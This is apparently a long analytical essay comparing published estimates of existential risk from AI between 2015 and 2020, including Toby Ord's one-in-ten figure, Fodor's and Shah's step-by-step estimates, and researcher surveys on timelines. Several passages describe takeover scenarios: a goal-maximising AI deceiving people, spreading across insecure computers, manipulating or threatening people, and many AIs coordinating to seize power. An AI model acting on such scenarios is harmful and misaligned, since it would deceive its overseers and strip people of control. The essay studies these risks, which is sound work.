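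Gleave's 60 to 70% is the probability that a significant risk will exist, not that harm will follow. If a "significant risk" meant a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a 65% chance of facing one would mean a 6.5% chance of disaster from that source. Gleave had said earlier that he was reasonably optimistic things would "work out okay" without a safety community, which would make no sense if he thought catastrophe was more likely than not. Yet AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, last updated in 2023, lists his figure in a column for the probability of a very bad outcome. The same column includes Christiano's 10%, although that figure is not a probability.

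Gleave was optimistic mainly because he found the arguments for catastrophe incomplete. They tended to go from a superintelligent AI to the death of all humans without explaining the steps in between. To succeed, the AI would have to outwit all of humanity, which would know a good deal about how the AI worked and would start with control of the law and property. He accepted that people might give an AI great power, or that killing everyone might be easier than it seems. Missing steps do not make an argument's conclusion false, which may be why he still thought the work worthwhile.

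### MacAskill's argument from priors

MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the lowest of the five figures. Aird lists it as a 1% existential risk in the twenty-first century, taken from an interview with 80,000 Hours. The figure covers every cause, so his estimate for AI alone over that period could be at most 1%.

MacAskill's argument starts from how long humanity might last. If there could be a million centuries of human history, then before looking at any evidence, the chance that this one is the most important is one in a million. A century with a high risk of existential catastrophe would be extraordinarily important, because people living in it could save or lose everything that comes after. The claim that this is such a century therefore needs very strong evidence, and he did not think the arguments about AI were strong enough.

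The multiplication Christiano attempted supports him. A civilisation that faced a 10% risk every century would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a hundred centuries, so anyone who expects a long future must believe that dangerous centuries are rare.

But people today live near the beginning of the million centuries, when technology is changing quickly and machines may soon match human abilities, so this century is not a random draw. A transition of that kind can happen only once, and most of the risk could fall in the few centuries around it. This is the best reply to MacAskill because it starts from the premise that dangerous centuries are rare and gives a specific reason to think this is one of them, though it does not establish how large the danger is.

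MacAskill's 1% is about twenty times the risk suggested by humanity's survival so far. Humans have existed for at least 2,000 centuries without going extinct. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a risk of 1 in 2,002 for the next century, or about 0.05%. MacAskill must therefore have thought that this century was considerably more dangerous than the average one.

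Shah wrote that, judging by their numbers alone, he and MacAskill seemed to disagree greatly. After discussing it, he concluded that they agreed on most of the considerations but combined them differently. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a randomly chosen safety researcher who shared his 90% estimate. Shah's and MacAskill's estimates concern different events, but the gap between 10% and 1% may partly reflect how much weight each gave to a prior.

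### People who gave no number

Five of the best-known participants in the debate, Russell, Yudkowsky, Ng, Hanson and Bostrom, had no well-known estimate for AI that a reader in early 2020 could have cited. Aird's list of estimates, as it stood in May 2020, includes nothing by the first four, and only a 2002 estimate by Bostrom of at least 25% for existential disaster from any cause. AI Impacts' later list has no entries for Russell, Ng, Hanson or Bostrom, and its first entry for Yudkowsky dates from 2022. Neither list is complete (AI Impacts omits Musk's remark, for example), so one of the five may have mentioned a number in a talk or an interview that the compilers missed.

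Those who were worried expressed their concern without giving probabilities. Bostrom called a chapter of *Superintelligence* "Is the default outcome doom?" Russell argued in print that the risk already deserved attention. In 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if ordinary life continued two years after an AI passed a very demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The remark suggests a very high conditional estimate, but neither it nor his bet with Caplan shows whether he meant 80% or 99%.

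Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, replied to a popular essay on superintelligence by the blogger Tim Urban. He wrote that many of those most worried, whom he did not name, were roughly 65 to 85% confident that machine superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Shah said he would not be surprised if the median among MIRI's researchers were around 50%. Both figures are second-hand, but they are several times higher than any estimate of catastrophe from the AI Impacts interviews.

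The sceptics were no more precise. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars implies that he thought the danger was remote, but he could have meant one in a hundred or one in a billion. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses in the meantime. Someone could agree with him about the timing whether they put the eventual danger at 1% or 20%.

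People with very low or very high estimates tended not to publish them, so opinion looks more uniform than it was. Suppose three people estimate 0.1%, three estimate 10% and three estimate 70%, and only the middle three publish. The published median would be 10%, the same as the median for all nine, but the published mean would also be 10%, when the mean for all nine is about 27%. Readers would not know that a third of the group expected catastrophe and another third dismissed it.

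The published figures may be biased, but the direction is uncertain because nobody knows how many people with very high or very low estimates are missing from the record. The figures are probably too low to represent people who worked on AI safety, because AI Impacts sought out optimists and MIRI's researchers gave no numbers. They may be too high to represent AI researchers in general, since people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to estimate it. The three answers of about 10% from August 2019 do not corroborate one another, because they measure different things and, as Aird warns, many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's estimates or discussed the subject together.

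The gap also affects comparisons with later years. AI Impacts' list first included Yudkowsky in 2022, with a probability close to 1 that advanced AI would kill everyone. Adding his estimate raised the average of the published estimates, but his 2016 comment suggests that he had been extremely pessimistic for years.

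## The one-in-ten estimate in The Precipice

*The Precipice*, published in Britain on 5 March 2020, contains a table of Toby Ord's estimates of the chance that each danger he discusses, including AI, will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. Most of the well-known participants in the debate had avoided giving such numbers.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
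|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
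| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Unaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human interests. The "other human-made risks" include lasting dystopias, nanotechnology and extreme scientific experiments.

The total is consistent with the entries. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is as follows (the two smallest risks make no visible difference):

1 − 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.18

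The total is about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. AI accounts for more than half of it, and without AI the same calculation gives about 9%.

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction when he interviewed Ord for *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode published two days after the book. Ord was estimating something broader, the chance that humanity fails to get through the century "with our potential intact". He said of AI, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He thought an AI that had gone badly wrong might well keep people alive, since they could be the most interesting thing within its reach. But they would exist to serve its purposes, and he counted that as an existential catastrophe.

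Ord also dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. If an AI took irreversible control in 2110 and the last people died in 2150, he would count the catastrophe within the 100 years his estimate covers.

### Fifty per cent times twenty per cent

In the interview, Ord split his figure for AI into two parts. He gave about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gave an 80% chance that humanity stays in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance that it loses control:

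P(catastrophe) = P(AI more intelligent than humanity) × P(loss of control | such AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The one-in-ten estimate is therefore unconditional, and the matching conditional estimate is one in five. Few people in this period gave both kinds of estimate.

Ord, whose first degree was in computer science, based his 50% estimate for smarter-than-human AI this century partly on his own knowledge of AI. He said it also matched surveys, in which typical AI experts and the public both gave about the same chance. He thought anyone with a wildly different number had the burden of proof.

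The surveys support him less clearly than that. James Fodor (2020) points out in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* that the book gives two very different dates from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave, on average, a 50% chance by 2061. Others, asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, gave a 50% chance only by 2138, a date that Ord put in a footnote. The earlier date implies a chance well above 50% by 2120, and the later one implies a chance below 50%. Ord's 50% lies between them, which is reasonable, but the survey results don't establish that particular figure.

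Public opinion does not match Ord's description, at least in the survey by Zhang and Dafoe, where the median respondent gave an 88% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2068. Ord may have had another poll in mind. If he had used 88% and kept his 20% for loss of control, his estimate for AI would have been about 18%.

Ord's case for the 20% begins with an analogy. People, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the planet's future because of their unique abilities to think, communicate and work together. If people built something that surpassed them in these abilities, they would give up the advantage that put them in control. Ord combined this with an older argument that a machine which patiently maximises some goal would have reasons to deceive people and take power from them. He said he would be a lot less concerned without the analogy and that argument. He would also worry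 much less about a system that only answered questions, provided that nobody could or would turn it into an agent.

Such a machine would not need robots. Ord imagined it spreading to millions of poorly secured computers and then paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it. He compared this to the rise of Hitler and Stalin, who each began with the power of one person and gained a large share of the world's military power by manipulating others.

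The analogy gives a reason to expect trouble, but no percentage. To estimate the size of the risk, Ord relied on the views of the researchers trying to align AI with human values, who were finding the work extremely difficult and were "not that hopeful". He concluded that it was hard to justify more than an 80% chance of success.

These researchers know the problem best, but people who think alignment is easy have little reason to make a career of it. The researchers also did not all agree with Ord's description. Shah, for example, gave a 90% chance of safety.

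Ord also took his two numbers from different groups. For the arrival of advanced AI he cited AI researchers in general, and for the danger he cited alignment specialists. The 2016 survey had asked machine-learning researchers about both. Given HLMI, their mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% and their median was 5%. Either figure, multiplied by Ord's 50%, gives a much lower result:

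- with the mean, 0.5 × 0.09 = 4.5%
- with the median, 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%

The comparison is imperfect because a researcher might not consider a permanent loss of control "extremely bad". Still, the choice of experts alone could explain a two- to fourfold difference.

### Where to start without evidence

Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, suggested that a cautious person who lacks strong evidence should start from a very low probability and move up only slowly. Ord disagreed. He thought that demanding proof of a surprising claim helps guard against false positives in scientific debate but is a poor way to form one's own beliefs. If AI researchers think there is an even chance of creating something that replaces humans as the most intelligent thing known, he saw no reason to start by assuming that humans would stay in charge. He would start with a chance of losing control "somewhere between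 5% and 95%".

If the AI has a 50% chance of arriving, that range corresponds to an overall risk of 2.5% to 47.5%. Ord's 10% is towards the lower end. But someone who starts at a 5% risk given that the AI arrives, and finds the arguments unpersuasive, will stay near an overall risk of 2.5%, so the starting point matters a great deal when evidence is scarce.

Koehler then objected that this reasoning could justify alarm about anything poorly understood, including dangers nobody has thought of. Ord accepted that ignorance alone does not justify alarm, but said AI was different because there were positive arguments for expecting a loss of control.

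Ord's disagreement with MacAskill, who according to Wiblin put the risk from all causes this century below 1%, also came largely from their different starting probabilities. MacAskill had argued that any one century is very unlikely to be the most important of perhaps a million. Ord replied that some events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so an early one rules out later ones. He argued that the starting probability should therefore be higher for early centuries, and suggested counting people instead of centuries. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which led him to a starting chance not far from one in twenty that this is the most important time. He also objected that MacAskill's starting chance of one in a million would almost rule out extinction this century before anyone had looked at the dangers.

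One in twenty is the probability that a century is the most important, and a century could be the most important because of something good rather than a catastrophe. The reply removes an objection to a figure as high as one in six, but that figure still depends on the arguments about particular risks.

Koehler also thought a 20% chance of disaster was a stronger claim than it sounded, because humanity would cause the disaster itself and hardly anyone would want it. Ord agreed that people would probably refuse to switch on a machine if its danger were obvious. But he pointed out that states had built nuclear weapons partly because the weapons could cause mutual destruction, and he expected the evidence about AI to remain disputable. Some developers would put the danger at 50% and others at 2%, and those with the low estimates would go ahead.

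This can happen even if developers judge the danger correctly on average. Suppose the true risk is 20%, five developers estimate it at 2, 10, 18, 30 and 40%, and each will build the machine if its own estimate is below 5%. The estimates average 20%, but the developer with the 2% estimate still builds the machine.

### A total that assumes a response

Ord's total of one in six already includes his expectation that people will respond to the danger. He put the total at about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought people would probably remove one and, with enough effort, could remove practically both.

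Ord expected humanity to respond because the two largest risks he named, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technologies that would take time to mature. He thought clear signs of their power and some near misses would alert people to the danger in the meantime. He also believed that the case for protecting humanity's future could persuade almost anyone if people stopped presenting it as a puzzle about tiny probabilities and enormous numbers.

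Ord published the lower number as his main estimate because it fits the ordinary meaning of a probability, a best guess at whether something will happen. A business-as-usual estimate depends on what "usual" means, which he found hard to define. It could mean that the effort to reduce risk stays at its present level, or that it keeps growing at its present rate.

Ord gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone in the interview. Doubling every entry in his table gives a total of 33%, almost exactly his one in three, and puts AI at one in five. But if the response lowered only the risk from AI and the other entries stayed as they are, the AI figure would have to start at about 27% to produce the same total. An estimate that assumes no further safety work should therefore be higher than Ord's one in ten, even if its author agrees with him about the danger.

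Shah's 10% assumed no further effort by longtermists. With their help, he guessed 5%. He compared this 5% with Ord's one in five, since both figures assume that advanced AI is certain or nearly certain to arrive, and he called the fourfold difference small given the uncertainty. Later in the same exchange, he decided that he had been too optimistic about sudden jumps in AI's abilities and added about four percentage points. His 9% was then almost the same as Ord's overall 10%, although Ord still thought advanced AI about twice as dangerous. The totals were close because Ord gave such AI only an even chance of arriving within his time limit, while Shah's figure had no time limit.

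Ord asked readers not to treat his estimates as precise. According to Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), the table's caption describes them as showing the right order of magnitude and adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, the range is about 3% to 30%. With the other entries unchanged, the total risk would be between 12% and 36%.

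Aird thought that even this range was surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He also pointed out that the error cannot be symmetrical, because the true risk could be a hundred times lower than one in ten but not a hundred times higher.

In the interview, Ord was less concerned with precision. He said that a 2% estimate of the risk from AI would be "just not all that different" from his own 10%, because a little evidence can shift an estimate fivefold when so much depends on judgement. He described his 10% as the average of a broad range of possible risks, which further evidence might narrow. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to be nearly harmless or to carry a 20% risk will also estimate 10%, and should expect to abandon that estimate after learning which is true.

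Ord added that a 2% risk and a 10% risk would not warrant very different actions. That is right about whether to work on AI safety at all, but less so about how to divide effort among risks. At 2%, AI would fall below engineered pandemics in his table, and the total risk would drop to about one in ten. Fodor quotes Ord's statement in the book that the differences between risks make it "extremely important to prioritise our efforts on the right risks".

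Ord kept his probability estimates separate from the scientific evidence in his chapters. He said readers need not feel compelled to accept the estimates, but that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks using only words such as "serious" and "severe". Those words could describe a one-in-a-million danger, which is still enough to justify wearing a seat belt, or a far larger one.

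### The same figure in 2018

Ord had given the one-in-ten estimate before 2020, in a conversation with MacAskill at a London conference, published as EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018). Asked about the next hundred years, he said there was "something like a one in six chance" that humanity would not make it through the century. When MacAskill asked him to divide this by cause, Ord gave AI "something like 10%" and biological risks about 5%. He put climate change and nuclear war below 1% each and left most of the remainder to unknown risks.

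Those numbers leave only about 2.5% for everything except AI and biology. Ord said during the talk that unknown risks perhaps deserved more, and in the book he gave them one in thirty. He also gave engineered pandemics one in thirty, down from 5% in the talk. His estimates for AI and for the total risk did not change.

In 2018 Ord was less sure about the risk if people did not respond. He first put it at "one in two, or one in three", then said that he had not really tried to estimate it and that it might be a third or a half. By March 2020 he had settled on about one in three.

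His reasons for worrying about AI were also much the same, though he used gorillas as his example instead of orangutans. The fate of gorillas depends on human choices, and he expected humanity's fate to depend, by default, on any more capable agent that people created. He added that Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had both said publicly that the danger was serious. He did not yet split the 10% into a chance that the AI arrives and a chance that people lose control, so nobody could tell from the talk whether he thought such AI was unlikely to arrive or fairly safe.

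Ord wrote years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, that he had to finalise the book's text long before publication. The printed estimates therefore date from well before the book came out, although he stood by them in the interview.

### Fodor's four steps

Replies to Ord in 2020 ranged from flat rejection to an estimate five times his own. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020), a May post on the legal advocacy group's blog, praised his treatment of natural risks but said that anyone who announces a one-in-six chance of the world ending "has not a clue what he's talking about". This is a fair warning to readers who might mistake one in six for a scientific finding. It is weaker against Ord, who offered the number as his own degree of belief, and it would apply equally to a critic's estimate of one in a thousand.

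Fodor accepted that people could estimate the risk but argued that Ord had greatly overstated it. He complained that the book, at more than 400 pages, did not explain how Ord had reached his numbers, which made them impossible to check. The podcast includes a partial explanation, but the 20% then needs explaining.

Fodor divided the danger into four steps and judged how likely each was, given the ones before it. He called the first as likely as not and the other three "unlikely", which he took to mean 10% each. The result is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Shah replied with his own numbers for the same steps and then with a changed version of them.

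| Step | Fodor | Shah, one dominant AI | Shah, many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It gains the power to take over | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 for power and motive together |
| It has a motive to take over | 0.1 | 0.3 | see above |
| It kills everyone or keeps control for good | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Result | 0.05% | 1.2% | 7.9% |

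Fodor and Ord both put the chance that advanced AI arrives at 50%, though Fodor criticized Ord's use of surveys. He argued that AI researchers have no training in forecasting technology, that they made wildly optimistic predictions in the 1950s and 1960s, and that overcoming the limits of deep learning may take new ideas. Their estimates differ only in the chance of losing control, which Fodor puts at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and Ord puts at 20%.

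Fodor argued that intelligence alone does not bring power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan were not the greatest minds of their time. They mostly took over existing organisations, and they depended on loyalty and fear, which a machine without a body would struggle to inspire. Shah saw no reason why an AI could not deal with people through a screen, as everyone was doing during the pandemic. He added more generally that whatever mental ability lets someone dominate the world, future AI might have more of it than any human. This answers Fodor's point about intelligence, but it doesn't show that AI will acquire that ability. Shah's own estimate for a single AI gaining such power was half of Fodor's.

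Fodor thought that Ord's account of an AI's motives assumed a machine that always tries to get the highest possible reward. People often settle for an outcome that is good enough, and an AI might do the same. An AI might also be a computer simulation of a human brain, and people could shape its values by raising it much as they raise children. Shah agreed that Ord's argument had a gap here. He preferred Russell's version, which starts from what AI researchers are trying to build. If their goal is a machine that is very good at achieving an objective written down in advance, then success would be dangerous, because nobody can write down everything that people care about.

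Another commenter thought this argument was no better, because nobody will build anything close to a perfect optimiser. He compared it to warning against larger bombs because a large enough one would collapse into a black hole. He thought the real danger was that training would accidentally give an AI the wrong goals. Shah shared that worry but said his own argument needed only a machine much better than people at optimising. They did not resolve the disagreement, but both thought AI was dangerous enough to justify safety work.

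Fodor's last step makes the most difference, accounting for a factor of ten in the roughly 24-fold gap between his result and Shah's first one. Fodor argued that a superintelligent agent's goals could change over time, as human societies have changed within the limits set by evolution, so an AI that dominated people might one day stop. Shah thought the chance of this was below 1%. He said there was no reason to hope that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later change its motives in a way that set people free.

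Shah's argument about this step is stronger than Fodor's. The figure applies only if the AI already has both the power and the motive to take over, and permanent control or extinction then seems likely. Fodor gave a reason why control might end, but the mere possibility that goals change is not nearly enough to support a 90% chance that control would end in time to leave humanity's potential intact.

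Fodor's steps describe one AI that outmatches everyone else, but Shah expected the world to contain many AI systems. If a large share of them had a motive to take power and could coordinate, he thought they would very probably succeed. For this scenario, he put the chance of motive and power together at 10%, and his result rose from 1% to 8%. Much of the difference between Fodor's and Ord's estimates therefore depends on which route to disaster the steps describe, because a chain of conditions for one route gives only that route's probability, and the others have to be added.

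Fodor warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously, and his estimate does depend heavily on how he converted words to percentages. If he had read "unlikely" as 20% in all three places, the same arguments would have given 0.4%, eight times his estimate. He also put extinction from an engineered pandemic at about two in a million. If both of his figures replace Ord's, the total is still about 5.6%, mostly from unforeseen and other human-made risks, which Fodor did not examine.

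### Garfinkel and Shlegeris

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1 to 1%. He gave the figure in 2020 while answering readers' questions, and said that AI was the only entry in Ord's table he meaningfully disagreed with. He would have given somewhat lower estimates for the other human-made risks too, because killing almost everyone is very hard and complex societies have re-emerged after earlier collapses.

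Garfinkel had come to doubt the classic arguments for AI risk that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made famous. A questioner proposed a rule of thumb of about 10% for people who accept those arguments and about 1% for people who reject them but still expect AI to become very powerful this century. Garfinkel found this reasonable, but noted that it matched his own views and that someone fully convinced by the arguments might go well above 10%. So he disagreed with Ord about the chance of losing control. If he shared Ord's 50% estimate for the arrival of such AI, he would put that chance between 0.2% and 2%. He still considered his overall estimate more than high enough to justify a lot of work on the problem.

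Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, gave an estimate of 50%, higher than Ord's. Ord put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if advanced AI arrives, so even certainty that it would arrive could raise his overall figure only to 20%. Shlegeris must therefore also have disagreed with Ord about the loss of control.

| Person | Overall estimate | Chance that the AI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
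|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Garfinkel | 0.1–1% | not given | 0.2–2%, if arrival is 50% |
| Ord | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Shlegeris | 50% | not given | at least 50% |

The four people's overall estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and differences in how likely they think the AI is to arrive can explain very little of that gap. Better forecasts of when advanced AI will come would therefore have done almost nothing to bring their estimates closer.

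### What "unaligned AI" covers

Aird questioned neither of Ord's two numbers. He wanted to know which event they described, because as far as he could see the book does not define "unaligned AI" exactly and the table has no other entry for AI. He listed five things that the term might cover:

- AI that is not trying to do what its operators want
- AI that is trying to, but makes a catastrophic mistake
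- AI that obeys its operators when they are malicious or hungry for power
- AI that follows the values people think they hold, when on reflection they would reject them
- AI without goals of its own that makes the world more dangerous, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers

Ord's chapter is mostly about the first. He also mentions, as "other threats", people gradually handing over power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful AI. Aird could not tell whether the one in ten included these. If it did not, Ord might have considered them negligible, but that is hard to believe because he listed even a one-in-a-billion risk from exploding stars separately. If he instead thought they mattered but did not estimate them, his total for all AI risks would be above 10%.

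In the interview, Ord explained his 20% as the chance that humanity loses control of its future after creating something more intelligent than itself. That would include a gradual slide that ended with machines in control. It seems to exclude a nuclear war caused by military software less intelligent than humans.

Misuse is harder to classify. If a dictator used obedient AI to rule forever, everyone else would lose control over the future, but a human would still be in charge. Ord had named permanent totalitarianism as a kind of existential catastrophe in his 2018 talk, and the table includes dystopias in "other human-made risks", a group with a total risk of one in fifty. A dictatorship maintained by AI may belong there. If so, the one in ten is roughly an estimate for AI that escapes human control, and Ord's total for all catastrophes involving AI would also include an unknown share of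 other risks in the table.

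## Whether the figures moved between 2015 and 2020

Ord's one in ten was the last prominent estimate of the period. The table lists it with the earlier estimates, in the order people gave them.

| Answers given | Source | Event | Condition | Horizon | Statistic | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | "Extremely bad" outcome (existential catastrophe) | HLMI exists | Long run | Mean | 18% |
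| February 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | Infinite impact from AI | None | 100 years | Range | 0–10% |
| May–June 2016 | Grace and colleagues | "Extremely bad" outcome (e.g. human extinction) | HLMI exists | Long run | Median | 5% |
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | Serious catastrophe from machine intelligence | None | 100 years | Range | 1–10% |
| 2018 | Ord | Humanity fails to make it through the century because of AI | None | 100 years | Own estimate | About 10% |
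| July 2019 | Metaculus | Extinction from any cause | None | By 2100 | Median | 1% |
| August 2019 | Shah | Extinction by AI with goals of its own | No further work by longtermists | None | Own estimate | About 10% |
| August 2019 | Christiano | Failure to align AI | None stated | None | Expected share of the future's value lost | About 10% |
| September 2019 – March 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | "Extremely bad" outcome (e.g. human extinction) | HLMI exists | Long run | Median | 2% |
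| January 2020 | MacAskill | Existential catastrophe from any cause | None | 21st century | Own estimate | 1% |
| March 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | None | 100 years | Own estimate | 1 in 10 |

The table omits Baum and colleagues' illustrative 25% and the figures from Musk, Gleave and the American public, which do not measure the probability of a catastrophe.

Most of the rows differ in the event, the condition, the horizon or the statistic, and often in several of these, so the lower figures in the last column after 2013 don't show that concern fell. Only two pairs of estimates answer nearly the same question. Machine-learning researchers' median fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, and Ord's estimate for AI was about 10% in both 2018 and 2020.

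### People who gave an estimate twice

Two surveys can produce different results because different people answered them. Comparing estimates from the same person avoids this problem, although the person may have understood the question differently each time. Three people are known to have given more than one estimate around this period.

| Person and event | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
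| Armstrong, humanity does not survive AI (2014); existential risk from AI (2020) | 33–50% | 5–30% |
| Ord, catastrophe from AI | About 10% (2018) | 1 in 10 (2020) |
| Ord, catastrophe from any cause | 1 in 6 (2018) | 1 in 6 (2020) |
| Shah, without further work by longtermists | 10% (2019) | About 15% (2020) |
| Shah, with their work | 5% (2020) | About 9% (2020) |

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2015 report with Pamlin, changed his estimate the most, and he became less worried. In a 2014 interview, he first gave humanity a two-in-three chance of surviving AI, then lowered it to 50%. He explained that the 50% was for truly superintelligent AI, and that he would say 60% for AI in general. These answers imply a risk of about 33%, 50% and 40% respectively. He also said that the number "fluctuates a lot".

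In 2020 Armstrong put the probability that AI is an existential risk at roughly 5 to 30%, "depending on how the problem is phrased". He presumably meant the chance of a catastrophe, though his wording literally describes the chance that a danger exists. This range is entirely below his earlier one, but the two may not be comparable, because the 50% in 2014 assumed a superintelligent AI and he may not have assumed one in 2020. He could have reached the new figure without changing his mind about how dangerous such an AI would be. For example, if he thought there was a 60% chance that anyone would build it and kept his conditional estimate at 50%, the result would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, the top of his 2020 range.

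Ord's unchanged AI estimate is somewhat better evidence, because he evidently reconsidered his numbers between the talk and the book, changing the entries for engineered pandemics and unknown risks. However, he stated his estimates as round fractions that could be wrong by a factor of three, so a change in his view from 9% to 12% would probably not have shown up.

Shah raised his figures in the discussion under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. He wrote that he had recently been thinking about worlds in which AI's abilities jump suddenly and had become pessimistic about them. He thought this should "maybe" add about five percentage points to his estimate without further work by longtermists and about four to his estimate with it. The estimate with that work rose to 9% from the 5% he had first given earlier in the same discussion. He didn't mention any new AI system.

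The revision looks more like the repair of an omission than a response to events. Shah had put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI improved suddenly. If his original 10% covered only gradual progress, and he then added an 8% chance of a sudden jump, the result would be:

0.92 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.70 ≈ 0.15

The two additions also imply that he expected safety work to help much less after a sudden jump. He had guessed that longtermists could remove half of the original ten percentage points of risk, but they would remove only one of the five added points.

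Even the higher figure, 15%, is within the range Shah said he might have given on a different day in 2019. When another commenter joked that people might have to stop calling him an optimist, he replied that even at 5% he would be on the pessimistic side at the Future of Humanity Institute. He had guessed that the median at MIRI was around 50%. If he was right about both, typical estimates at the two institutes differed by far more than his own estimate changed.

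### When researchers expected human-level AI

Unconditional estimates also depend on timelines. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. In their 2016 survey, respondents' average forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Other respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning every occupation, and their average forecast did not reach 50% for 122 years.

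The forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ by 77 years because of how the question was worded, and they cannot both be right. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task they can do every occupation, and full automation cannot come later than HLMI.

The format mattered as well. The team asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for an event to become 10, 50 or 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely the event was within a given number of years. A consistent forecaster would give compatible answers to both. AI Impacts lists the medians:

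| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a given period |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do a truck driver's job | 10 | 50% in 10 years |
| Machines can do a surgeon's job | 30 | 50% in 50 years |
| Machines can do an AI researcher's job | 50 | 10% in 50 years |
| HLMI | 40 | 30% in 40 years |
| Full automation of labour | 90 | 3% in 50 years |

For truck drivers, the two formats agree exactly. The gap grows as jobs become harder to automate, and for AI researchers, 50 years meant a 50% chance in one format and 10% in the other. Respondents seem to have had fairly definite expectations about the near future and much vaguer ones about later years. The largest discrepancy is in the answers for the next 20 years, when the median chance was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

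Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. They asked about HLMI's effect on humanity in only one way, and that effect is even more remote than HLMI's arrival. The 5% figure from that question could have been just as sensitive to wording.

The timelines hardly changed over the next three years. The new respondents Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 gave even odds of HLMI by 2060. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result with the same method and got 2058, three years earlier than the published date. The two-year change between the surveys is therefore smaller than the difference made by the averaging method. The new respondents were also forecasting something easier, since their definition of HLMI did not require machines to do every task. They might have given a later date if the definition had stayed the same.

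The team could match 49 people across the two surveys, and they saw the same definition both times. Their date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This is the best evidence from repeated answers, and it suggests that these researchers came to expect HLMI later, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

The format affected answers in 2019 too. Zhang and colleagues write that people asked for a year gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for a probability, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the timelines were about 43% shorter (e^−0.57 ≈ 0.57). Even at 43%, the effect is much larger than any change between the surveys. The regional difference in 2016 is also much larger than those changes. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it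 in 74.

Other forecasts from the period are roughly compatible with the surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked a wider group a nearly identical question. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Shah expected faster progress. In 2019 he gave about a 50% chance of human-level AI within two decades through a broad training process similar to how babies learn.

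In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the executive director of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, wrote that the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years was at least 10%, "with moderate robustness", and at least 1%, "with high robustness". Transformative AI meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He needed only a minimum to justify spending money on the subject, and someone who believed the chance was 40% could have written the same sentence. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent among those asked for a probability also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky's statement therefore does not show that Open Philanthropy expected advanced AI sooner than researchers did, and it does not estimate the danger.

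### AlphaGo and GPT-2

Grace's team began collecting answers in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Nobody had asked machine-learning researchers the same questions before the match, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison.

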